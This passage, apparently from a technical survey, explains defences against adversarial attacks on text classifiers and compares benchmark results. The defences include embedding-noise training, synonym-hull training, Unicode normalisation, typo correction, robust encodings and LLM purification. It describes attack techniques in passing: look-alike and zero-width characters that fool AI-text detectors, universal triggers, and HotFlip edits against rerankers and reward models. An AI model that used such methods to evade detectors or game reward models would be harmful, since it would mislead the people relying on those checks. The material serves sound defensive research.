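The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ leaves a shift unchanged if its length is at most $\epsilon$ and otherwise shrinks it to length $\epsilon$. Suppose a text has one word, its embedding has two numbers, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$. The shift starts at zero. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so the first step moves the shift to 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient stays the same, the second step moves it to (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. The projection then multiplies the shift by 0.75 to reduce its length to 0.15, which gives (0.09, 0.12).

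Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *FreeLB* that an adversary that shifts embeddings is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because the shifted embeddings usually correspond to no actual word. This holds only if the radius $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach the embeddings of the replacement words. A small ball around "funny" may not contain "comical" or any other word, in which case training never covers a real substitution.

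### PGD, FreeLB and FreeLB++

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes $K$ of these steps and updates the parameters using the final shift. Finding that shift requires $K$ forward and backward passes through the network, and PGD discards the intermediate results.

FreeLB ("free large batch") makes use of those intermediate results. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings can also give the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB saves the parameter gradient at every step and makes one update with their average:

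$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate, and $\delta_0$ is a small random shift. The update is the same as for a batch $K$ times as large, in which each text appears with shifts ranging from slight to severe.

Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs and did not test it against reworded text. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, it raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the much stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

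Li and colleagues turned FreeLB into a stronger defence, FreeLB++, by removing the projection and taking more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). Without the projection, each step lengthens the shift by at most $\alpha$. A shift that starts at zero therefore has length at most $t\alpha$ after $t$ steps, so the number of steps controls how far from the original embeddings the training explores.

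### Training over a word's synonyms

A ball around a word extends equally far in every direction, although the word's synonyms lie only in some of them. ASCC restricts the shift to the region that the synonyms span. If a word has $T$ permitted forms with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_T$, counting the word itself, ASCC allows any weighted average of them:

$$\hat v = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1$$

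These averages form the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest convex region that contains them all. ASCC uses gradients to find the most damaging weights. For "funny", these might be 0.1 on the word itself, 0.7 on "comical" and 0.2 on "humorous". Such a mixture is not a word, so ASCC adds a penalty for spreading the weight across several words. Its training loss, like that of TRADES, combines the error on the original text with the difference between the outputs on the original and altered text.

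Dong and colleagues compared regions of different shapes using an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The box in the table is the smallest box that contains all the synonyms and has sides parallel to the axes. It comes from Jia and colleagues' method, which also computes the worst case differently from ASCC.

| Region used in training (LSTM on IMDB) | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
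|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Convex hull of the synonyms (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The hull did better than the box on all three measures, so the box probably lowered clean accuracy more than necessary. The penalty on mixtures similarly raised a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2% and its accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training against shifts that no attacker could make seems to waste some of the model's capacity.

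ASCC still lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy by six points. Much of the gain in robustness and much of the loss of clean accuracy come from the word embeddings, which ASCC trains along with the rest of the network. When Dong and colleagues put ASCC's embeddings into an LSTM and trained it normally, it scored 84.1% on clean reviews and 73.4% under the genetic attack. With standard embeddings, it scored 88.5% and 7.9%.

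DNE, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), also trains on weighted averages of synonyms. It picks the initial averaging weights at random and, at prediction time, averages the model's outputs over several randomly altered copies of the text. Dong and colleagues object that its search for weights can move towards mixtures far from any real word.

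### The 2021 benchmark

The papers that introduced these methods tested them with different models, attacks and limits. Li and colleagues compared them under the same conditions in 2021, and their results are still a useful baseline, although BERT is small by current standards. They trained BERT with each defence and attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, within the limits on queries and changed words described earlier. The attacks could try at most 50 candidates per word, and each altered text had to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

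The table leaves out TextBugger. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are other methods that add noise to embeddings. SAFER and RanMASK average predictions over randomly altered copies of the text and can also provide proofs of robustness.

| Defence | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
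| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
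| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

The methods that add noise to embeddings maintained or raised clean accuracy, while those that train over synonyms lowered it. ASCC, one of the synonym methods, lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy on AG News and 4.3 on IMDB. It was also far less robust than in Dong and colleagues' tests, partly because the attacker no longer used the defender's synonym list.

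FreeLB++ had the best results under TextFooler on both datasets. Its clean accuracy was also higher than the undefended model's, by 0.6 points on AG News (about 46 of the 7,600 test items) and 1.1 points on the other dataset. TextFooler still lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on each dataset. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK beat it by nearly eight points and plain FreeLB by two, though a two-point gap on 1,000 texts could easily be chance.

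Against TextFooler on AG News, RanMASK loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy and gains 18.8 points under attack. By the earlier break-even calculation, it raises overall accuracy only if more than 13% of queries are adversarial. The threshold is about 19% for ASCC and roughly 0.5% for augmentation, while FreeLB++ raises overall accuracy whatever the share of adversarial queries.

### Why noise can raise clean accuracy

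When $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is close to linear inside the ball, and the worst shift simply follows the gradient. The worst loss is then approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(X+\delta) \approx L(X) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_X L(X)\|$$

Training on shifted embeddings resembles ordinary training with an added penalty on how sensitive the loss is to the embeddings. A model can fit a training review by relying on fine details of its embeddings that happen to go with the right label. These details seldom recur in new reviews, so penalising this reliance can raise accuracy on clean text. Discouraging this kind of overfitting is called regularisation.

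If this explanation is right, noise should help most when labelled data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-large mostly fit this prediction. FreeLB raised the score from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, which has about 8,500 training sentences, and from 92.2 to 92.6 on QQP, which has 364,000 pairs of questions. But scores on some other small tasks rose by less than a point. Tsipras and colleagues had found a similar effect in images, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when there were very few training examples.

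Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy a lot on full-sized image datasets. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, it lowered an image classifier's clean accuracy from 96.3% to 85.0%. The difference from text is probably due in part to stronger training. The image classifier trains against the full change that the attacker may make, while the noise usually used in text training may be too small to reach even one synonym. Training over all the synonyms, as ASCC does, lowers clean accuracy in text too.

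### How much noise, and how many steps

Li and colleagues varied the bound $\epsilon$ on AG News:

| Method | Bound $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
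| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

At $\epsilon = 1$, the results are the same as with no bound, because the steps never produce a shift that large. Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise with the bound. This is roughly true of PGD, but FreeLB's clean accuracy falls from 95.5% to 94.9% at the largest bound, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack is highest at the smallest bound.

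A difference of half a point in clean accuracy may reflect chance or details of the set-up, since FreeLB scored 94.7% in the main comparison, lower than any of its three scores here. The gains under TextFooler are much too large to explain this way. With the bound removed, PGD and FreeLB are almost equal under TextFooler, so most of PGD's deficit against FreeLB++ in the main table comes from the small bound.

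The trade-off is clearer when the number of steps varies. For FreeLB++ on AG News, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose up to 5 steps. From 5 to 30 steps, accuracy under attack kept rising while clean accuracy fell, and beyond 30 both fell. Li and colleagues used 30 steps for their main table, so the 95.1% clean accuracy reported there is below the method's best, though still above the undefended model's 94.5%.

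For PGD without a bound, clean accuracy also peaked at 5 steps, but accuracy under attack peaked at 10. FreeLB++ may work with more steps because its average always includes the early, mild shifts, whereas PGD trains only on the last and most severe one. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps produce embeddings so unlike the original text that training on them harms the model.

### Training against triggers

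Universal triggers add words instead of replacing them. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, trained a sentiment classifier against three-word triggers that turn negative predictions positive, such as "vividly thought-provoking captivating". Each round, they searched for new triggers against the current model, put triggers in front of randomly chosen training sentences, and trained again. The data came from SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. After 100 rounds, they had these results:

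| Training data in each round | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original set, plus a copy with triggers on 60% of it | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original set, plus a copy with triggers on all of it | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only the copy with triggers on all of it | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The last row shows a gain in both columns, and Arockiaraj and colleagues suggest that this is because the triggers made the training data more diverse. But the table can't establish that the defence preserved clean accuracy, because they measured accuracy only on sentences with the label that the trigger is meant to flip, here the negative ones. A classifier that labelled everything negative would score 100% in both columns. Training with positive-sounding triggers in front of negative sentences could well push a model in that direction, and the resulting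 errors would appear only on positive sentences.

Results also varied from run to run. In shorter trials of 20 rounds, accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 84.1% without a trigger and from 11.4% to 23.1% with one, and the two showed no clear relation.

### Results since the benchmark

A defender can also penalise sensitivity directly, without searching for a bad shift. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud compute a matrix $M$ whose entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on how fast the network's $i$-th output can change with its $j$-th input. If the inputs change by $\delta$, output $i$ changes by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. The training loss includes the sum of all the entries of $M$. This sum acts like the gradient penalty above, but it limits sensitivity for all possible inputs, not just the training texts.

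For small networks, their results are better than ASCC's on both measures:

| Training | IMDB, convolutional: clean | IMDB, convolutional: PWWS | Yahoo, BiLSTM: clean | Yahoo, BiLSTM: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 90.2% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 67.0% |

A BiLSTM reads the text in both directions. With the penalty, clean accuracy was slightly higher on IMDB. On Yahoo, a dataset of questions and answers on ten topics, it was 1.7 points lower, less than half of ASCC's drop.

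For a model that uses BERT's embeddings, Bouri and Saoud report 92.1% accuracy on clean IMDB reviews and 90.6% under TextFooler, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. The comparison is unsound because the FreeLB++ figure and most of the others in their table match Li and colleagues' benchmark, while their own attack used TextFooler's default settings on 500 reviews. With the same method, S4, a more recent type of network, reached only 52.6% under TextFooler. Its clean accuracy with ordinary training was about 88%.

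*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested these training methods on larger models that score texts instead of labelling them. A reranker scores how well a passage answers a search query, and a reward model scores a chatbot's replies. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage or a bad reply until it outscores a good one. The paper compared PGD, training on HotFlip's edits, training on texts with irrelevant material inserted, and a combination of all three plus simple misspellings and word swaps.

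| Training | Reranker: task score | Reranker: HotFlip success | Reranker: inserted-sentence success | Reward model: accuracy | Reward model: HotFlip success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5 | 97.9% | 21.1% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| HotFlip | 61.5 | 88.3% | 21.8% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| PGD | 62.2 | 97.6% | 20.1% | 63.3% | 92.7% |
| Insertions | 61.9 | 100% | 0.2% | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| Combined | 62.4 | 94.5% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 64.7% |

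(The inserted-sentence attack counts as a success if an irrelevant sentence raises the score of a relevant passage.)

Performance on clean inputs held steady or rose in nearly every case, partly because Tamber and colleagues chose each method's strength to minimise loss on clean development data. In a larger reward model, stronger combined training raised that loss above its level with no defence. Too many steps had a similar effect in FreeLB++.

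Robustness to one kind of attack carried over poorly to others. Training the reranker with PGD or HotFlip barely protected it against inserted sentences, and training it on insertions made it slightly easier to fool with HotFlip. Combining the methods protected it against a broader range of attacks without further reducing its performance on clean inputs.

Most of the word-level attacks still succeeded. Tamber and colleagues gave the attacker a large budget, with up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, so their success rates aren't comparable with those in the 2021 benchmark. The defences mainly made attacks take more steps. Against the reward model, HotFlip needed an average of 94 steps after ordinary training and 272 after combined training, counting each failure as 512 steps.

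## Mapping altered spellings and wordings back to a common form

A defender can try to undo an attacker's alterations before the text reaches the classifier, instead of training the classifier to handle altered text. If "fo0lish", "foollish" and "foolish" all become "foolish", these misspellings don't help the attacker. But the defender doesn't know which inputs an attacker has altered, so clean inputs have to go through the same transformation, which can damage them.

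The risk of damaging the text depends on how easily the defender can identify the original. A Cyrillic letter in an English word has one obvious original. A typo may have several possible originals, and nothing in the text shows which word a synonym replaced.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that look alike. An attacker who swaps the Latin "a" for the Cyrillic one changes the classifier's tokens but not what a reader sees. Inserting invisible zero-width characters between letters has the same effect.

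Unicode's own normalisation procedures don't solve the problem. *Data interference* (2025) explains that they merge characters that Unicode defines as equivalent, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. They don't merge the two kinds of "a", which only look alike. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, with or without the standard procedure, NFKC. A table that maps each look-alike to its Latin letter cut this to 2%.

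Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a fuller clean-up on nine such detectors. It deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and then applies NFKC. After a zero-width attack, the clean-up restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed some original characters. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of the attacked human texts as AI-written before the clean-up and 1.0% afterwards, which is the rate it was set to produce on clean text.

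A longer table did more harm than good. Unicode's full list of confusable characters removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short 47-pair table, but it did not restore detection. It also made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more clean human texts, which the short table never did. The full list links ordinary characters, such as the digit 0 and the capital O, so it probably changes a lot of unaltered text.

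It also matters whether the defender cleans the training text, the incoming queries or both. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tried all the combinations on another detector of AI-written text. The table shows the share of AI-written texts it caught when the threshold allowed 1% false positives:

| Training text | Incoming text | Caught, unaltered texts | Caught, all texts including attacked ones |
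|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.98% | 96.57% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 95.44% | 94.52% |
| Normalised | Raw | 95.28% | 79.48% |

Normalising only the incoming text lowered the score on unaltered texts by 0.2 points. Normalising the training text was worse because much of it came from RAID, a collection that includes attacked copies of its documents. Normalisation turned 35.4% of a RAID sample into exact duplicates, which the training pipeline discards, so the detector lost many examples of attacked text. Normalising the incoming text helped against only two of the twelve kinds of attack, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces.

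Mady and colleagues tested only English. Their clean-up also strips accents and other diacritics, which should undo the insertions that defeated AraBERT. But in many languages these marks distinguish words, and a table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a genuine Russian message.

### Correcting typos

A spelling corrector has to infer which word the writer meant. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a small recurrent network in front of the classifier to do this. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and the letters in between without their order. From these and the surrounding words, it predicts one of 10,000 vocabulary words or marks the word as unknown. The defender can then leave an unknown word as it is, replace it with the neutral word "a", or pass it to a second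 recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words.

The attacker could add, drop, swap or mistype a letter inside one or two words of a film-review sentence. These are the results for BERT:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Corrector, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
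| Corrector, second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate corrector was less robust than one that made more errors. The second recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% when unknown words were replaced with "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can get by misspelling a word, as a share of the misspellings tried. Sensitivity was 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with "a", so using "a" left the attacker fewer different inputs to try on the classifier.

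Replacing unknown words can lower accuracy on clean inputs when those words matter. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two news sentences mean the same thing, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the corrector replaced correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone kept clean accuracy at 89.0% and still raised accuracy on inputs with two typos from 31.0% to 81.5%. The test had only 200 examples, so the five-point loss is ten sentence pairs. The corrector would probably replace dialect words and slang too, since many of them won't be among its 10,000 known words.

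### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues gave the attacker far more freedom, allowing one typo in every word as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Under this rule, "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. A corrector that uses context is hard to analyse here, because a typo in one word can change how it corrects another.

Their defence, RobEn, doesn't try to recover the intended word. It groups words that typos could confuse and gives each group a single code. If $\pi$ is the function that turns a word into its code, a text of $L$ words becomes

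$$\alpha(x) = (\pi(x_1), \pi(x_2), \dots, \pi(x_L))$$

The classifier trains on encoded texts and sees only codes when it makes predictions.

Jones and colleagues illustrate the grouping with "at", "aunt", "abet", "abrupt" and "about". Two words are linked if one typo in each can produce the same string:

| Linked words | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | abnt |
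| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | aboupt |

RobEn treats a string outside its vocabulary as a typo of the most common word that could have produced it, so "aet" gets the code for "at". If all the words that typos can confuse, such as "at", "aunt" and "about", share one code, no typo can change the encoding, but the classifier can't tell those words apart. Giving each word its own code lets the classifier distinguish them, but an attacker can then misspell "aunt" as "aut", which RobEn encodes as "at".

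Stability measures how well an encoding resists typos. Let $\rho(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$ in ordinary text, and $B_\pi(w)$ the set of codes that the attacker can produce from it. For a clustering $C$,

$$\text{Stab}(C) = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B_\pi(w)|$$

Fidelity measures how well the encoding keeps different words apart. Let $v_w$ be a vector with a 1 in the position for $w$ and 0 everywhere else, and let $\mu_{c(w)}$ be the average of these vectors over the words in $w$'s cluster, weighted by frequency. Then

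$$\text{Fid}(C) = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\|v_w - \mu_{c(w)}\|^2$$

Merging a rare word with a common one loses little fidelity, and much less than merging two common words, because the average stays close to the common word. A classifier trained on the codes will treat the shared code much like the common word, so it makes most of its mistakes on texts with the rare word.

RobEn combines the two measures, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

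$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\text{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C)$$

A higher value is better, although the paper speaks of minimising it. To see how the balance works, suppose that the five words make up a whole language, with invented frequencies of 60% for "at", 30% for "about", 5% for "aunt", 4% for "abrupt" and 1% for "abet". Three possible clusterings score as follows:

| Clusters | Stab | Fid | $\Phi$ at $\gamma = 0.3$ |
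|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.86 |
| {at, aunt, abet} and {about, abrupt} | −1.01 | −0.18 | −0.76 |
| Each word alone | −1.12 | 0.00 | −0.78 |

With two clusters, "abet" is the only word that a typo can move to another code, because "abot" counts as a typo of "about". The clustering's stability is therefore −(0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2) = −1.01. The two common words keep separate codes, so the clustering loses little fidelity and scores best of the three. At $\gamma = 0.5$, giving each word its own code would score better.

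There are too many possible clusterings of 100,000 words to compare them all, so RobEn uses agglomerative clustering. It starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination raises $\Phi$ the most, stopping when no merge raises it. At $\gamma = 0$ only stability counts, and the best solution puts all words connected by a chain of links into one cluster, even if the words at the two ends share no typo. For BERT, each cluster is encoded as its most common word, so that BERT can still use what it learned about that word in pretraining.

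### Why RobEn's robust accuracy can be exact

A sentence may have hundreds of millions of misspelled versions but very few encodings. If two of its words can each take two codes and every other word has only one, the sentence has 2 × 2 = 4 possible encodings. Running the classifier on all four shows whether any permitted typo can cause an error. On SST-2, the film-review task in GLUE, 66% of the sentences had a single encoding under agglomerative clustering. Jones and colleagues counted any text with more than 10,000 encodings as a failure, but only 0.009% of the test texts had that many.

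The table gives averages over six GLUE tasks. The attack was a beam search that tried only a small sample of the possible typos, so the robust accuracy figures for the first three systems are upper bounds.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
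| RobEn, stability only | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

RobEn with agglomerative clusters lost 10.1 points of clean accuracy. By the earlier break-even calculation, it raises overall accuracy if more than about 13% of queries are adversarial. The corrector loses slightly less on clean text but gains much less under attack, so its break-even point is about 22%. RobEn's loss was 3.9 points on MRPC but 15.5 on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and a single merged word may change the answer.

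Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus the boundary error, here the share of correctly labelled texts that typos can flip. At $\gamma = 0$ on SST-2, typos flip almost no labels, but clean accuracy is low. Raising $\gamma$ a little separates common words that share few typos, and clean accuracy rises faster than the share of flipped texts. If $\gamma$ rises further, RobEn also separates words that typos easily confuse, so the flipped share grows faster than clean accuracy and robust accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.3$ because it gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2's development data, and used the same encoding for all six tasks.

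The defence loses less clean accuracy when the permitted changes don't link words into chains. Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who may rearrange the inner letters of every word. Every rearrangement keeps the same first letter, last letter and sorted inner letters, so it stays in the group of words that share them. Accuracy with the defence was 81.4% both on clean inputs and under attack. Without the defence, BERT's accuracy was 4.8 points higher on clean inputs but fell to 15.7% under attack.

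RobEn's errors on clean text come from rare words as well as merged ones. If the vocabulary lacks "owt", northern English for "anything", RobEn treats it as a typo of a more common word such as "out". An unfamiliar name that resembles no known word becomes a blank. RobEn encodes each word separately, so it can't use the rest of the sentence to avoid these mistakes.

### One code for each group of synonyms

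Merging can also protect against word substitutions. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) assign each word a code, working from the most common word to the rarest. For each word without a code, their method looks at up to ten near neighbours in the embeddings that TextFooler also uses. The word takes the code of the closest neighbour that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. Any of these neighbours still without a code are then given the same one. If "comical" shares a code with the more common "funny", the classifier receives "a warm and comical film" as "a warm and funny film".

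The method hardly lowered BERT's clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Clean: ordinary | Clean: synonym encoding | PWWS: ordinary | PWWS: synonym encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| AG News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 66.8% |

The figures under attack overstate the defence's robustness. Wang and colleagues attacked only 200 correctly classified texts per dataset, so the figures exclude texts the classifier got wrong before any attack. They also built the attacker's synonym sets from the same embeddings as the defender's. A language model such as the one in BERT-Attack could produce a replacement from outside the cluster. ASCC lost much of its robustness when the attacker stopped using ASCC's synonym list.

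The encoding loses nuance because near neighbours in these embeddings are often not true synonyms, as Chiang and Lee found. A word can also get its code through a neighbour, so one cluster may contain words that are quite far apart. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary ones, and a convolutional network lost only 2.4 points. This result is reassuring for classifying news topics but less so for sentiment. BERT lost more on IMDB than on AG News, although three smaller networks lost more on AG News. Merging "good" with "superb" would probably do more harm if the classifier had to predict a star rating.

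Raising the maximum distance between synonyms works much like lowering $\gamma$. As the distance grew, clean accuracy on IMDB fell slightly, while accuracy under attack peaked at a distance of 0.5 and then fell as the clusters took in unrelated words.

### Rewriting with a language model

Fixed codes merge the same words in every text, whereas a language model can use the context and, ideally, change only what the attacker changed. Gupta and colleagues built a rewriter, ATINTER, by training T5, a model that turns one text into another, to reverse TextFooler's edits. They trained it to restore the original from partly or fully altered texts. They also trained it to reproduce unaltered texts, so it learned to leave clean inputs unchanged.

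The table shows their results for BERT, with "adversarial accuracy" (100 minus the success rate) in the attack columns.

| Dataset | Clean: BERT | Clean: with ATINTER | TextFooler: BERT | TextFooler: with ATINTER | DeepWordBug: BERT | DeepWordBug: with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 92.0% | 4.8% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| MR | 84.2% | 84.3% | 10.7% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 32.5% |
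| MNLI | 83.5% | 83.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| AG News | 94.9% | 94.7% | 18.2% | 73.0% | 38.9% | 49.7% |

ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by at most half a point. It worked well against TextFooler on AG News, but most attacks on the other three datasets still succeeded. It helped less against DeepWordBug's misspellings, which it had not seen in training, and hardly at all against BAE on SST-2, where the figure went from 33.9% to 34.2%.

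Increasing the T5 rewriter from 60 million to 3 billion parameters raised average accuracy on SST-2 under five attacks from 21.9% to 45.9%, while clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 92.4%. The rewriter also transfers to some extent. A version trained on SST-2 raised accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 18.2% to 30.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Rewriting also slows prediction, which took 95 milliseconds on average, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier.

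Other methods need no examples of attacks. *Purification*, a term from image research, means adding noise to an input and using a generative model to remove the noise and the attack together. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) hides random words in several copies of a text and has a masked language model fill the gaps. One round of this gave poor results, but with repeated rounds BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack rose from 2.8% to 51.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.0%. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose only from 19.4% to 34.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Gietz and Kalita (2024) extend this approach in *MaskPure* and report success against both misspellings and word substitutions.

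Refilling words at random can replace a decisive word with a plausible but wrong one. A large language model can instead rewrite the whole text with some understanding of it. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite AG News items that TextFooler had altered, and report that BERT's accuracy on them rose to 81.3%. However, their prompt included the correct label, which a real defender wouldn't have, and asked GPT-3.5 for a sentence that the classifier would give that label.

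Without the instruction to match the correct label, accuracy was 78%, though the prompt apparently still revealed that an attack had caused a misclassification. A plain request for a paraphrase, which any defender could make, gave 52.7%, well above the 19.4% for BERT without a defence but far below the headline figure. The reported clean accuracy of 95.1% is for the classifier alone, so it doesn't show how paraphrasing would affect accuracy on clean news items.

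In one of their examples, the original news item said that US consumer prices fell in July as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed, but GPT-3.5 rewrote it to say that prices fell because of a significant increase in energy costs. The topic classifier still got the label right because both versions are business news, but a classifier that checked facts or predicted market reactions could easily go wrong.

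Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, used GPT-3.5 as a purifier and gave it only information that a defender would have. They told it that a text might have been attacked, and asked it to leave natural texts unchanged and repair the rest with as few edits as possible. With GPT-3.5 also acting as the classifier, the purifier reduced the average success rate of a set of attacks written by a language model from 42.3% to 13.2% across six tasks. The reported clean accuracy is for the unprotected classifier, so it is unclear how often the purifier altered texts that needed no repair.

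Clean text can look like an attack. One attack added a sad-face emoticon to a glowing review, and the purifier left it there until Lin and colleagues gave it more specific instructions. A purifier that always deleted emoticons would defeat this attack, but it would also remove the only sign of disappointment from some genuine messages. Another attack inserted "not" before "a charming and often affecting journey". The altered review really is negative, though Lin and colleagues count the purifier's failure to undo the change as a weakness. A purifier that deleted "not" would also change the meaning of honest negative reviews.

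These tests of large models are also easier than the test of ATINTER, in which Gupta and colleagues let the attacker query the rewriter and classifier together, so the search could find edits that survived rewriting. Moraffah and colleagues purified texts that TextFooler had prepared against the unprotected classifier. Lin and colleagues had a second model attack the purified texts again, and accuracy after purification was 96.1% in the first round and between 83.6% and 91.4% in the next four. However, the attacking model did not search for edits that would survive purification. Such a search can make a large difference, as it did when TextFooler attacked Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained model directly.

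## Proving that no allowed substitution changes the label

When an attack fails, a more thorough search might still succeed. Some defences are therefore designed to prove that no member of $B(x)$ gets a wrong label, without checking each member. Such a proof is called a certificate. Most certificates for text come either from calculating the range of scores the classifier could give, or from a vote over many random variations of the text.

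### A box around the synonyms

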